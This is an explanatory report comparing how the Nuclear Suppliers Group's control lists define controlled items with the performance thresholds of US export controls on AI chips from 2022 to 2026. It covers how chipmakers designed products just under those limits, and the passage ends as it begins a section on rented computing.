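# Trigger lists and performance thresholds in US export controls on AI chips

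## How the nuclear supplier lists define and update what they control

Export controls are laws that require companies to get government permission before selling certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. A control list specifies which ones. An exporter compares its product with the entries, and if one fits, it applies for a licence and officials weigh the buyer, the destination and the stated use. If none fits, the product can usually leave the country without official review, so the wording of the entries largely determines which exports officials examine.

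In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export rules, began to control advanced AI chips under ECCN 3A090, which defines them mainly by measured performance. Chipmakers have repeatedly designed products to fall just below its limits. Nuclear exports offer a longer-running comparison, because the main supplier governments have kept common control lists since the 1970s.

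The nuclear lists define some items by the purpose their makers designed them for, some by a measured property such as strength or speed, and some by name. Names work well for substances. The entry for chlorine trifluoride gives only the name and formula, which is enough because the compound is the same whoever makes it. But a manufacturer can easily give a machine a new model number, so the drafters have relied on purpose and measurement for equipment.

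### Purpose: the Trigger List

The purpose method comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in March 1970. Its Article III.2 covers nuclear material, as well as equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing fissionable material. Members may supply these to a state without nuclear weapons only if the nuclear material is under safeguards, the accounting checks and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that nobody diverts it to weapons.

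The treaty never defines the phrase. The NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026) recounts that fifteen supplier states therefore met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on what it covered. They produced a list, which the IAEA published in September 1974. It is called the Trigger List because exporting anything on it "triggers" the demand for safeguards.

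The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) began in 1975, when seven governments, including the Soviet Union, met in London to tighten the terms of nuclear supply. India's 1974 nuclear test had shown that a state could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. The group published its guidelines in 1978, with a Trigger List that built on the Zangger Committee's. It now has 48 participating governments. According to the group's own history, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), a new entry must meet the "especially designed or prepared" standard for processing, using or producing special fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. On a plain reading, "prepared" extends the standard to equipment made for another purpose and later adapted.

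The entry for gas centrifuges in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) shows how this works. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a thin-walled cylinder, the rotor, so that the heavier isotope collects towards the wall. The entry first describes the whole machine, which has a rotor 75 to 650 mm across that spins in a vacuum, with its wall moving at around 300 metres a second or more. An internal baffle, and fixed tubes that feed and extract the gas through at least three channels, distinguish it from other centrifuges. The entry then lists the individual parts: rotor tubes, bellows, baffles, end caps, bearings, motor stators, housings and the scoops that draw off gas. A further section covers the equipment around the machines, from feed ovens to valves.

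The rotor tube entry combines purpose with physical specifications. It covers cylinders especially designed or prepared for centrifuges that also have walls of 12 mm or less, a diameter of 75 to 650 mm, and one of a few strong, light materials, such as maraging steel (a very strong nickel steel) capable of a tensile strength of 1.95 gigapascals or an aluminium alloy capable of 0.46. These figures describe a known machine rather than rank centrifuges by how well they enrich. Some of the fixed parts have little that can usefully be measured. The drafters concede that these parts are easy to make and need no unusual materials, but add that a plant needs so many of them that the size of an order can reveal its use.

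Before a listed item can be exported, the recipient government must give formal assurances that exclude any use leading to a nuclear explosive device. A state without nuclear weapons must also have an IAEA agreement in force that safeguards all the nuclear material in its present and future peaceful activities, not just the imported item. The NSG adopted that requirement in 1992. Anyone who later receives the goods must give the same assurances. Even then, the supplier should refuse unless it is satisfied that the transfer will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. Enrichment equipment carries further conditions. For example, suppliers should seek a binding promise never to enrich beyond 20%.

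A buyer could try to get round a list of machines by buying a machine in pieces, with rotors from one country and bearings from another. Separate entries for parts prevent much of this. General Note 1 addresses the rest by stating that the transfer of component parts should not defeat the object of the controls. This commitment is loose. Each government is to take "such actions as it can", and all of them are to go on seeking "a workable definition for component parts", which means that they have not agreed on one. An official who suspects a piecemeal purchase can cite the note as a reason to refuse, but an exporter cannot tell from it which parts need a licence.

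The Trigger List is also open-ended, unlike numerical lists. The IAEA circular describes it as illustrative, and for reactors and reprocessing plants, governments reserve the right to apply the guidelines to unlisted items inside the plant boundary. The Zangger Committee has still kept adding detail to its own version, for instance on centrifuges in February 1984 and on most other enrichment methods in April 1994.

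### Measured properties: the Dual-Use List

Many goods that a weapons programme needs have ordinary customers too, and no one can say that their makers designed them for nuclear use. For these the NSG adopted a second list in 1992, the Dual-Use List. It is a closed list with narrow technical wording, and many of its entries turn on numbers. Three from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) bear directly on centrifuges:

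- Maraging steel capable of an ultimate tensile strength of 1,950 megapascals or more at 20 °C, except for pieces that measure 75 mm or less in every dimension.
- Aluminium alloys capable of 460 megapascals or more at 20 °C, in tubes or solid cylinders with an outside diameter of more than 75 mm.
- Frequency changers with a multiphase output of at least 40 volt-amperes, an operating frequency of 600 hertz or more, and frequency control better than 0.2%. An item must have all three properties.

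A frequency changer, or inverter, converts electric current to a chosen frequency to drive a motor at a chosen speed. The frequency is worth watching because a rotor 100 mm across whose wall moves at 300 metres a second turns about 950 times a second, while mains current alternates at 50 or 60 cycles a second.

The NSG also uses thresholds, and its two lists share some of them. The Dual-Use List's 1,950 megapascals equals the 1.95 gigapascals in the Trigger List's rotor entry, and both lists use 600 hertz for frequency changers. When items meet the same thresholds, their intended purpose determines which list applies. An inverter built for centrifuge motors belongs on the Trigger List and requires full safeguards. A general-purpose motor drive with the same figures belongs on the Dual-Use List, which has lighter conditions. The supplier should obtain a statement of the use and place of use,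 along with an assurance against explosive or unsafeguarded nuclear activity, and then judge the risk of diversion itself. A drive that reaches only 590 hertz falls outside the dual-use entry.

Several provisions make the controls harder to avoid. "Capable of" covers steel both before and after heat treatment, so a mill cannot escape the control by shipping the steel soft for the customer to harden. Under General Note 3, a controlled component inside an uncontrolled machine can still need a licence if it is the principal element and the buyer could feasibly remove it. A technical note lists the names under which vendors market suitable frequency changers, such as "variable speed drives", so selling one under another name does not exempt it. In 2012 the NSG also added software and unlocking codes that raise a frequency changer's performance to the controlled level. Without that entry, a company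 could have avoided the control by selling a drive capped below 600 hertz and sending the code afterwards.

In 2004 the NSG adopted a catch-all to back up the lists. Under it, governments should require a licence for an unlisted item if it is or may be intended for use in connection with a nuclear explosive activity. The catch-all covers goods on either side of any threshold, but it works only when somebody knows or suspects what the buyer intends.

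### The inverters that Pakistan bought

In 1976 British officials learned that Pakistan wanted to buy inverters from a company in the United Kingdom, Emerson Electrical Industrial Controls, ostensibly for an ordnance factory in Rawalpindi. The officials had reason to suspect that the inverters were for a centrifuge plant, but they could find no power in British law to stop the sale and let it go ahead. Early in 1978 Pakistan asked the same firm for more inverters, with a slightly different specification, and the British government asked the US government whether the Trigger List covered them. In *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*, a State Department memorandum with the British note attached, Locke (1978) replied that inverters might fall within the "spirit if not the letter" of the list.

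British officials wrote at the time that suppliers had known since 1975 that standard industrial goods could be used in nuclear plants, but had left them off the list because they were dual-use, according to Nonproarchive's *Pages 41-42 from FCO 37/2114* (2023), an archive's description of a Foreign Office file. Britain now changed its own law. Ministers required a licence for the inverters on order and decided to refuse it, according to Nonproarchive's *Pages 59-62 from FCO 372113* (2023), a summary of another file, and in November 1978 London asked other suppliers to take similar steps. This action came too late to stop at least one shipment, according to the National Security Archive's *Electronic Briefing Book No. 352* (2011), which also records mixed responses to the appeal. A West German diplomat was confident that his country's controls were more than adequate, although Pakistan had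 already bought dual-use technology there.

Britain also wanted the NSG to list such goods, but the group was inactive from 1978 to 1991, and its Dual-Use List came fourteen years after the British appeal. The NSG's history attributes the list to recommendations from the 1990 NPT review conference and to evidence that a treaty member had bought unlisted dual-use goods and used them to build Trigger List items, so Pakistan was not the immediate cause. The history does not name the treaty member, but the description fits Iraq.

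Pakistan bought a general industrial product that the list did not cover, because the list defined controlled items by their nuclear purpose. There was no numerical limit for Pakistan to slip under. The NSG eventually addressed this weakness of purpose-based definitions by adding numerical limits.

### How an amendment travels

The NSG's Consultative Group, which meets between the yearly plenaries, can ask a Technical Experts Group, for example, whether to add or delete an entry on either list or whether a parameter has become obsolete. The experts make recommendations, and the participating governments decide by consensus. The guidelines for the Trigger List require unanimous consent for any change. Any of the 48 participating governments, including Russia and China, can therefore block an amendment. The NSG has no secretariat and its guidelines are not legally binding, so an agreed change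 binds exporters only after a national government writes it into its own rules.

Governments can take years to agree on changes to the lists. They launched a fundamental review of both lists at the 2010 plenary in Christchurch and completed it in Prague in 2013 with 54 amendments. National adoption then takes more time. Readers can compare the dates for the United States using the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Understandings Reached* (2014) and a later BIS rule in the Federal Register (2023).

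| Change | NSG agreement | US rule | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| New factor for licence reviews; wording on five-axis machine tools | June 2005 | August 2014 | just over 9 years |
| Wording on coordinate measuring machines | December 2009 | August 2014 | over 4½ years |
| Maraging steel limit cut from 2,050 to 1,950 megapascals; unlocking software for frequency changers | June 2012 | August 2014 | about 2 years |
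| Wording on hydrogen isotope purification | June 2019 | August 2023 | over 4 years |
| Centrifuge rotor-making tools widened from 400 to 650 mm | June 2022 | August 2023 | 14 months |

The nine-year delay probably mattered least, although it looks worst. It affected a clarification that BIS said did not widen the control, and an extra question for licensing officers about whether the receiving country could prevent diversion. The delay on steel was more serious because, for two years after the NSG's governments had agreed that steel of 1,950 megapascals was sensitive, the matching US entry still began at 2,050.

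The last row does not show a longer delay that arose inside the NSG. During its 2010–2013 review, the group extended its centrifuge entries to rotors of up to 650 mm but left the limit for the mandrels and other tools that form those rotors at 400 mm. It noticed or settled the mismatch only in 2022, so for about nine years the list covered a 500 mm rotor but not the mandrel for making it.

According to slides for the 2026 NPT review conference (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026), the NSG posts each year's changes on its website after the plenary and sends them to the IAEA in three-year batches, and each government chooses whether to act on the website posting or the IAEA publication. The IAEA had published the 2019 changes by October 2019 and the 2022 changes within weeks, so nearly all of the American delay in those cases arose in Washington. The latest batch took longer. The decisions of 2023,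 2024 and 2025 came out together on 21 April 2026, two years and nine months after the July 2023 decisions were made.

The European Commission's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025), signed in September 2025 and published that November, incorporated the NSG's dual-use text of July 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). It came out sixteen months after the NSG's text and five months before the IAEA's. The EU list was already one plenary out of date, because in Cape Town in 2025 the NSG governments had changed the temperature range for turboexpanders, a kind of gas-cooling turbine, to match the machines' actual operating conditions.

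## The 2022 chip threshold and its 2023 rewrite

The US government restricted computer exports by speed before it controlled AI chips. In the 1990s it rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence to export those above a set threshold to certain destinations. Presidents repeatedly raised the threshold because ordinary computers kept reaching it. According to testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2000), in January 1996 the government lifted controls on most exports of computers up to 2,000 MTOPS, up from 1,500. For countries such as China and Russia, the limit rose to 28,000 in August 2000, according to GAO, the audit agency of Congress. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) raised it to 85,000, and GAO reported a further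 increase in January 2002 to 190,000, nearly seven times the limit set 17 months earlier.

Officials defended the last increase partly by arguing that machines with 32 Intel processors would soon be widely available. They also pointed out that a country could link many small computers to rival a supercomputer. GAO found that the increase was not "adequately justified", according to IT World Canada's *GAO*.

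The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance, a weighted count of trillions of floating-point operations per second. The bureau raised the limit on this measure too, for instance in 2016.

All these revisions kept rival countries some distance behind the best American machines but let them advance at the same pace. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called this a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only "a couple of generations ahead", and said that this approach no longer suited the strategic environment (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

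A fixed limit falls further behind the best chips over time because chips improve quickly. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a limit set at the best chip's performance would, five years later, be about one-eleventh of the performance of the best chip at that time.

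### The October 2022 test

Three weeks after Sullivan's speech, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) released the first version of ECCN 3A090. A chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips, apart from volatile memory, at a total of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions.
- Its peak speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the bit length of the operation, came to 4,800 or more.

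Most applications faced a presumption of denial, which means that BIS would refuse them unless the applicant showed strong reason otherwise.

The second condition includes bit length because AI chips can calculate with longer or shorter numbers and usually run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. Nvidia's A100, its leading data-centre chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 624 trillion 8-bit ones. Multiplying by the bit length gives 4,992 in both cases, 4% above the limit. The first condition reflects how developers train large AI models, dividing the work among hundreds or thousands of chips that have to keep exchanging results. Nvidia rates the A100's dedicated links at 600 GB/s, and its ordinary connection to the host computer adds another 64 GB/s. The A100 therefore met both conditions.

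But a chip escaped the rule if it fell below either threshold. In November 2022, about a month after the rule came out, Nvidia confirmed it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 GB/s, or 464 GB/s including the host connection. Its processing score was the same as the A100's, 4,992. The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the controlled transfer rate, so a cap that the buyer could lift with software would not have been enough. (The NSG had closed the same gap for frequency changers in 2012.) Nvidia said customers could not reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit.

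In March 2023 Nvidia did the same with its next generation. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a score of roughly 15,800, and has 900 GB/s links. For the H800, Nvidia cut the links to 400 GB/s and left 16-bit processing unchanged. The H800 could therefore be exported to China without a licence, even though its processing score was more than three times the control threshold.

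Slower links can leave chips idle until data arrives. Engineers can recover much of the lost time by overlapping communication with calculation and by dividing the model so that less data has to move. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

Within a year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) reached a similar view of such chips, writing that it had learned of others with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. It did not name them, but the description fits the A800 and H800. The new rule, released on 17 October 2023 and effective a month later, dropped interconnect bandwidth from 3A090, so slowing a chip's links no longer exempted it. The rule also extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to many other countries to hinder resale, though BIS would presume approval for most of those countries.

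In the rule, BIS answered a comment about how to measure the transfer rate by writing that it "retains this parameter" in the revised 3A090. This could mislead readers, because the control text contains no transfer rate limit. A transfer rate of 150 GB/s does remain in ECCN 3A991, a lower-level entry that covers much weaker chips and imposes no general licence requirement for China.

### Counting operations

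The 2022 rule's processing score counted "operations", but companies told BIS that the rule did not define the term and that the industry had no consistent definition either. The technical notes included bit-manipulation and bitwise operations, which one commenter said could cover any kind of data processing, including that inside a network switch. BIS replied that it had not meant to cover telecommunications equipment, which it classifies elsewhere. Another commenter pointed out that programmable chips have no ability to calculate until someone configures them.

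Bit length was also ambiguous. The 2022 notes defined it as the length of an operation's longest input or output, and AI chips commonly multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results in 32 bits. An exporter could therefore have scored the A100 at 312 × 16 = 4,992 or at 312 × 32 = 9,984. Both scores were over the limit, but a chip half as fast would have been under it on the first reading (2,496) and over it on the second (4,992).

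BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. It considered writing a practitioner's guide with its technical advisory committee, and decided that rewriting the entry would be simpler. The result was total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), which is the basic step in the matrix arithmetic of AI. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length now means that of the longest input to the multiplication, which removes the uncertainty about 32-bit sums. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds their scores together. If it handles several number formats, the exporter uses the one that gives the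 highest TPP.

For the A100, this gives 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, the same score as before on the narrower reading. The exporter has to use the manufacturer's advertised peak, even if no real program reaches it.

Many of Nvidia's advertised figures assume sparsity, a technique for skipping zeros. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that it works on Nvidia's chips only if at least two of every four values are zero. Sparsity doubles the A100's advertised 16-bit speed to 624 trillion operations per second. Both versions of the rule use the figure for "dense" data, which is 312 trillion for the A100.

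### Performance density

BIS added performance density because, if TPP had been the only test, a manufacturer could have made smaller chips and sold more of them. Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and the applicable area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the raised, three-dimensional kind used in modern chips. Silicon with older, flat transistors does not count, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap circuits from an old production line.

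BIS controls a chip with a TPP of 1,600, a third of the main limit, if it measures 200 square millimetres and so has a density of 8, but not if it measures 800 square millimetres and has a density of 2. A buyer could combine three of the small chips to equal a restricted chip, using 600 square millimetres of silicon, less than a single A100 uses. Three of the large chips would provide the same processing but take 2,400 square millimetres, making a cluster much more expensive to build.

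In 2002, officials treated the possibility of linking small machines as a reason to relax the limit on large ones, but in 2023 BIS responded to it by controlling some of the small ones too.

The rule sorts chips into two paragraphs, of which .a covers the most powerful:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| .a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| .a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| .b.1 | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
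| .b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

The A100's die measures about 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0. The chip meets both .a.1 and .a.2. The total performance limit in .a.1 and the density limit in .a.2 are each just below the A100's figures, which suggests that BIS used the A100 as its reference point, but BIS does not explain in the rule how it derived either number.

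Under the thresholds in the table, manufacturers could still sell data-centre chips with a TPP below 1,600 without falling under 3A090, whatever the chips' density. Chips with a TPP from 1,600 up to 2,400 are also outside 3A090 if their density is below 3.2, as are those from 2,400 up to 4,800 if their density is below 1.6. 3A090 covers all data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

The last of the free ranges is hard to use. A chip with a TPP of 2,400, less than half that of an A100, would need more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon to get its density below 1.6. Standard lithography machines cannot print a die larger than about 858 square millimetres, so the designer would have to join at least two very large dies. A single-die chip was therefore limited in practice to a TPP just under 2,400, and it needed a die of about 750 square millimetres or more to reach that. Nvidia's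 next chip for China, the H20, was just under that limit.

Because of the 1,600 floor, 3A090 does not apply to a chip with a TPP of 1,599 on 150 square millimetres, even though its density of 10.7 is well above the A100's. Buyers could still link large numbers of these chips, though they would need more boards, cables and power to reach the same total performance as they would with more powerful chips.

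### The exclusion for chips outside data centres

In 2022, the interconnect condition also kept gaming hardware off the list. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that went on sale that October, performs about 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its processing score is about 5,285, higher than the A100's. The first version of 3A090 did not cover it because it has no dedicated links to other chips, only the 64 GB/s connection to the host computer. Once BIS removed the interconnect condition, it needed another way to separate gaming cards from data-centre chips.

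Much weaker cards would also have come under the new limits. The RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, has a TPP of about 2,270 and a die area of 628 square millimetres, giving it a density of 3.6, which would put it in paragraph .b.2. Because the limits are fixed while consumer chips improve, each new generation would bring more ordinary products under control. When limits were set in MTOPS, the government dealt with this by raising them for everyone. Doing the same again would have meant giving up the fixed limit on the chips that BIS cared about.

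Note 2 to 3A090 excludes any chip that is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and has a TPP below 4,800. BIS explained that it added the note to keep the new limits from controlling more and more of these chips over time. This gives a numerical rule a purpose test, but the test excludes chips, whereas the nuclear Trigger List's "especially designed or prepared" test brings items under control.

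The RTX 4090 was too fast for this exclusion. In December 2023 Nvidia introduced the RTX 4090D for China, with 14,592 processing cores instead of 16,384. Scaling the 4090's performance by the number of cores gives the 4090D a TPP of about 4,707, 2% below the limit. The 4090D has a density of about 7.7, so it would have fallen under paragraph .a.2 if Nvidia had sold it for data centres.

The table below uses Nvidia's published dense figures, except for the 4090D's scaled value. The links column leaves out the connection to the host computer, and the last two columns give each chip's status for sale to China.

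| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Dedicated links (GB/s) | Die area (mm²) | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 826 | 6.0 | licence | licence |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 826 | 6.0 | free | licence |
| H100 | 989.4 | 15,830 | 900 | 814 | 19.4 | licence | licence |
| H800 | 989.4 | 15,830 | 400 | 814 | 19.4 | free | licence |
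| RTX 4090 | 330.3 | 5,285 | none | 609 | 8.7 | free | notification |
| RTX 4090D | 294.2 | 4,707 | none | 609 | 7.7 | free | free |

The phrase "designed or marketed" is a weak test because it depends on what the manufacturer intended and advertised, and a gaming card can do the same arithmetic in a server as in a home computer. If a Chinese company fills a data centre with 4090Ds, their classification under 3A090 does not change, although separate rules on supercomputers and military users may still apply. BIS did not define the phrase when it published the note, and asked the public how to make it more specific. But gaming cards lack fast links and carry less memory than data-centre chips, so they are poorly suited to training the largest models. The exclusion therefore weakened the controls less than the TPP figures alone would suggest.

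### The notification exception

BIS created License Exception Notified Advanced Computing for chips that it considered less dangerous but still wanted to know about. The exception covers data-centre chips in paragraph .b and chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more that were not designed or marketed for data centres, such as the RTX 4090. Data-centre chips in paragraph .a are not eligible.

To sell an eligible chip to China, the exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then have 25 calendar days to assess the risk. If they don't object, the exporter receives a confirmation number and can ship; otherwise it must apply for a licence. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year, compared with 200 additional licence applications from the revised rule. Nvidia could have tried this route for the RTX 4090, but it could export the 4090D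 without a notification or a licence.

In April 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) moved exports that need no notification, mostly to countries other than China, into a separate exception called Advanced Computing Authorized. It also allowed a single notification to cover repeated shipments of the same item to the same user, up to a stated quantity and value. Each notification must now include the chip's TPP and performance density, along with a data sheet or other document that shows its "intended design goal" and how the company markets it. Officials can check the two numbers by calculation, but they rely largely on the manufacturer's description to determine the chip's purpose.

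## From the H20 to rented computing, 2023 to 2026

The October 2023 rule ended unlicensed sales of the A800 and H800 to China, and Nvidia soon designed a replacement, the H20. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400. It uses the same 814 mm² die as the H100, with many of the computing circuits disabled. Disabled silicon still counts towards the applicable die area, so the performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. BIS controls data-centre chips in this performance range only if their density is 3.2 or higher. The H20 therefore fell outside 3A090, and Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence.

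The H20 has only 15% of the H100's processing performance, but its links run at the H100's full 900 GB/s, since BIS no longer limited link speed. It also has more memory than the H100 (96 GB to 80 GB) and more memory bandwidth (4,000 GB/s to 3,350 GB/s).

### Why memory bandwidth matters

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers set in training, from memory. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 needs at least 17.5 milliseconds to read those weights and less than half a millisecond to do the arithmetic for one token, so it spends nearly all its time reading memory. It can generate at most 57 tokens per second for a single user. An H100 calculates almost seven times as fast but needs 20.9 milliseconds to read the weights, which limits it to 48 tokens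 per second.

Operators usually serve many users at once, and the chip can read the weights once for all of them. In this simplified example, arithmetic speed starts to limit the H20 at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 only at nearly 300, so the H100 is much faster on large batches. Memory matters more again in long conversations, because the chip must also read stored data about each user's earlier text. The H20's slow arithmetic is a serious handicap in training, which processes many tokens at once.

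The H20 was thus weak for training models but good for running them. Neither TPP nor performance density depends on memory. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, before the government intervened.

### Memory, foundries and named chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first controlled memory as a separate component in December 2024, when its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the list as 3A090.c. HBM is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor. The entry covers stacks with a bandwidth density (bandwidth divided by area) above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. A typical HBM3 stack transfers 819 GB/s and occupies roughly 120 square millimetres, so its density is nearly 7. BIS noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit.

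The limits on importing HBM stacks made it harder for Chinese companies such as Huawei to build their own AI chips. Chinese companies could still buy the H20, which contains 96 gigabytes of HBM, because paragraph .c does not cover memory already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing.

The next rule addressed a verification problem. In 2024 investigators found that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had produced dies that ended up in Huawei's Ascend processors, although Huawei was barred from buying them. Another Chinese design company had placed the order. A foundry such as TSMC makes chips to other companies' designs and may not know what the finished product can do, especially if another company packages the dies.

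In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) shifted the burden of proof. Foundries and packaging companies must now presume that a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. They could overcome the presumption in three ways:

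- The designer is one that BIS has approved or authorised.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted destinations, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company approved by BIS makes a similar attestation.

A foundry can estimate the number of transistors from the die's area and the manufacturing process, without relying on the designer's account. The A100 has about 54 billion, while a leading phone processor of 2023 had about 19 billion. For chips without HBM, the rule raises the ceiling to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. These increases are a small return to the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected. They affect only the presumption, so a chip with 29 billion transistors still needs a licence if its TPP and density exceed the limits.

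In April 2025, BIS restricted the H20 without amending the published list, using its power to inform a company individually that a product needs a licence. Nvidia disclosed that it had received such a notice for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Intel told Chinese customers that the limits were 1,400 GB/s for memory, 1,100 GB/s for links and other connections, or 1,700 GB/s for the two combined. The H20's memory bandwidth was almost three times the memory limit. Other companies could not find these limits in 3A090, which still contained no memory test for processors.

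The new criterion covered the H20, but Nvidia again designed a chip to stay within the limit, as it had under the earlier criteria. Reuters reported that the RTX Pro 6000D, a model for China with ordinary graphics memory, had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s.

In July 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would grant the licences still required for the H20, and in August it began to do so. President Trump said that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. By then Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter ending in October.

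In May 2025, BIS published guidance warning that companies anywhere could break US law by using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips without permission, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology in violation of the export rules. BIS described the three chips as examples and extended the warning to other Chinese-designed chips that met the 3A090 parameters, so Huawei could not avoid it by changing a model number.

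### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with faster and larger memory, if the government received 25% of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed on 15 January. It left 3A090 unchanged, so these chips still need a licence. But it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, provided that the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and that the exporter meets further conditions.

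The table compares four chips with these limits, using manufacturers' figures for dense data.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,830 | 4,800 | yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | no |

The H200 is about a quarter below each limit. AMD's MI325X is 0.4% below the TPP limit and 8% below the memory limit. BIS names both chips as examples but does not explain how it chose the limits. The H200 has almost seven times the H20's processing performance and 20% more memory bandwidth, so the government had opened an export route for a far stronger chip than the H20, which it had stopped nine months earlier.

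The memory limit covers all dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), including HBM and ordinary graphics memory, so a designer gains nothing by swapping one for the other. It excludes memory that a chip reaches through its links if the exporter already counts that traffic as interconnect bandwidth. The applicant must report interconnect bandwidth, but the rule doesn't cap it. A designer could therefore try to move some memory traffic onto the links, though officials would see the interconnect bandwidth in the application.

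Several conditions make this route difficult for chips designed only for China. The applicant must state how many units of the product it has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. Exports to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the aggregate TPP (the TPP of all the chips added together) of those US shipments, counted from the product's launch to the date of the application. For example, the ceiling would be 100,000 H200s if US customers had received 200,000, and zero for a chip that no US customer had bought.

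A manufacturer might try to present a modified chip as the original product to use the original's larger allowance. The rule identifies the product by its TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power consumption, and the applicant must explain any change in specification since launch or earlier shipments. The manufacturer must therefore disclose a China version to the officials who decide on the licence, though the rule does not forbid modifications.

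BIS also says in its summary of the rule that eligible chips must have been on sale in the United States when it published the rule. The regulation itself sets no such date. A chip launched there later in 2026 would be ineligible under the summary, but could qualify under the regulation if it met the other conditions.

An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, but may test only a sample of the chips. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the sale. It confirms that the chip's processing performance, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity do not exceed the figures in the application. This is stricter than the classification test in 3A090, which relies on the manufacturer's advertised peak. The testing requirement also means that chips made in Taiwan must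 pass through the United States on their way to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that this routing let the government collect its 25% as a tariff.

Exports also must not delay US orders or divert foundry capacity from American customers. The applicant must rule out military use, describe the buyer's security and list any remote users from China and six other countries. Companies that rent out the chips need BIS's permission to pass model weights trained on them to undisclosed users.

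The new policy did not extend to Chinese companies' facilities abroad. An application to export H200s to a Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia, for example, still faced a presumption of denial. But the company could rent the same chips from a Malaysian operator.

### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

BIS had long treated remote access as outside its rules. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. A customer who rented computing power received no hardware, so BIS did not consider the rental an export to that customer.

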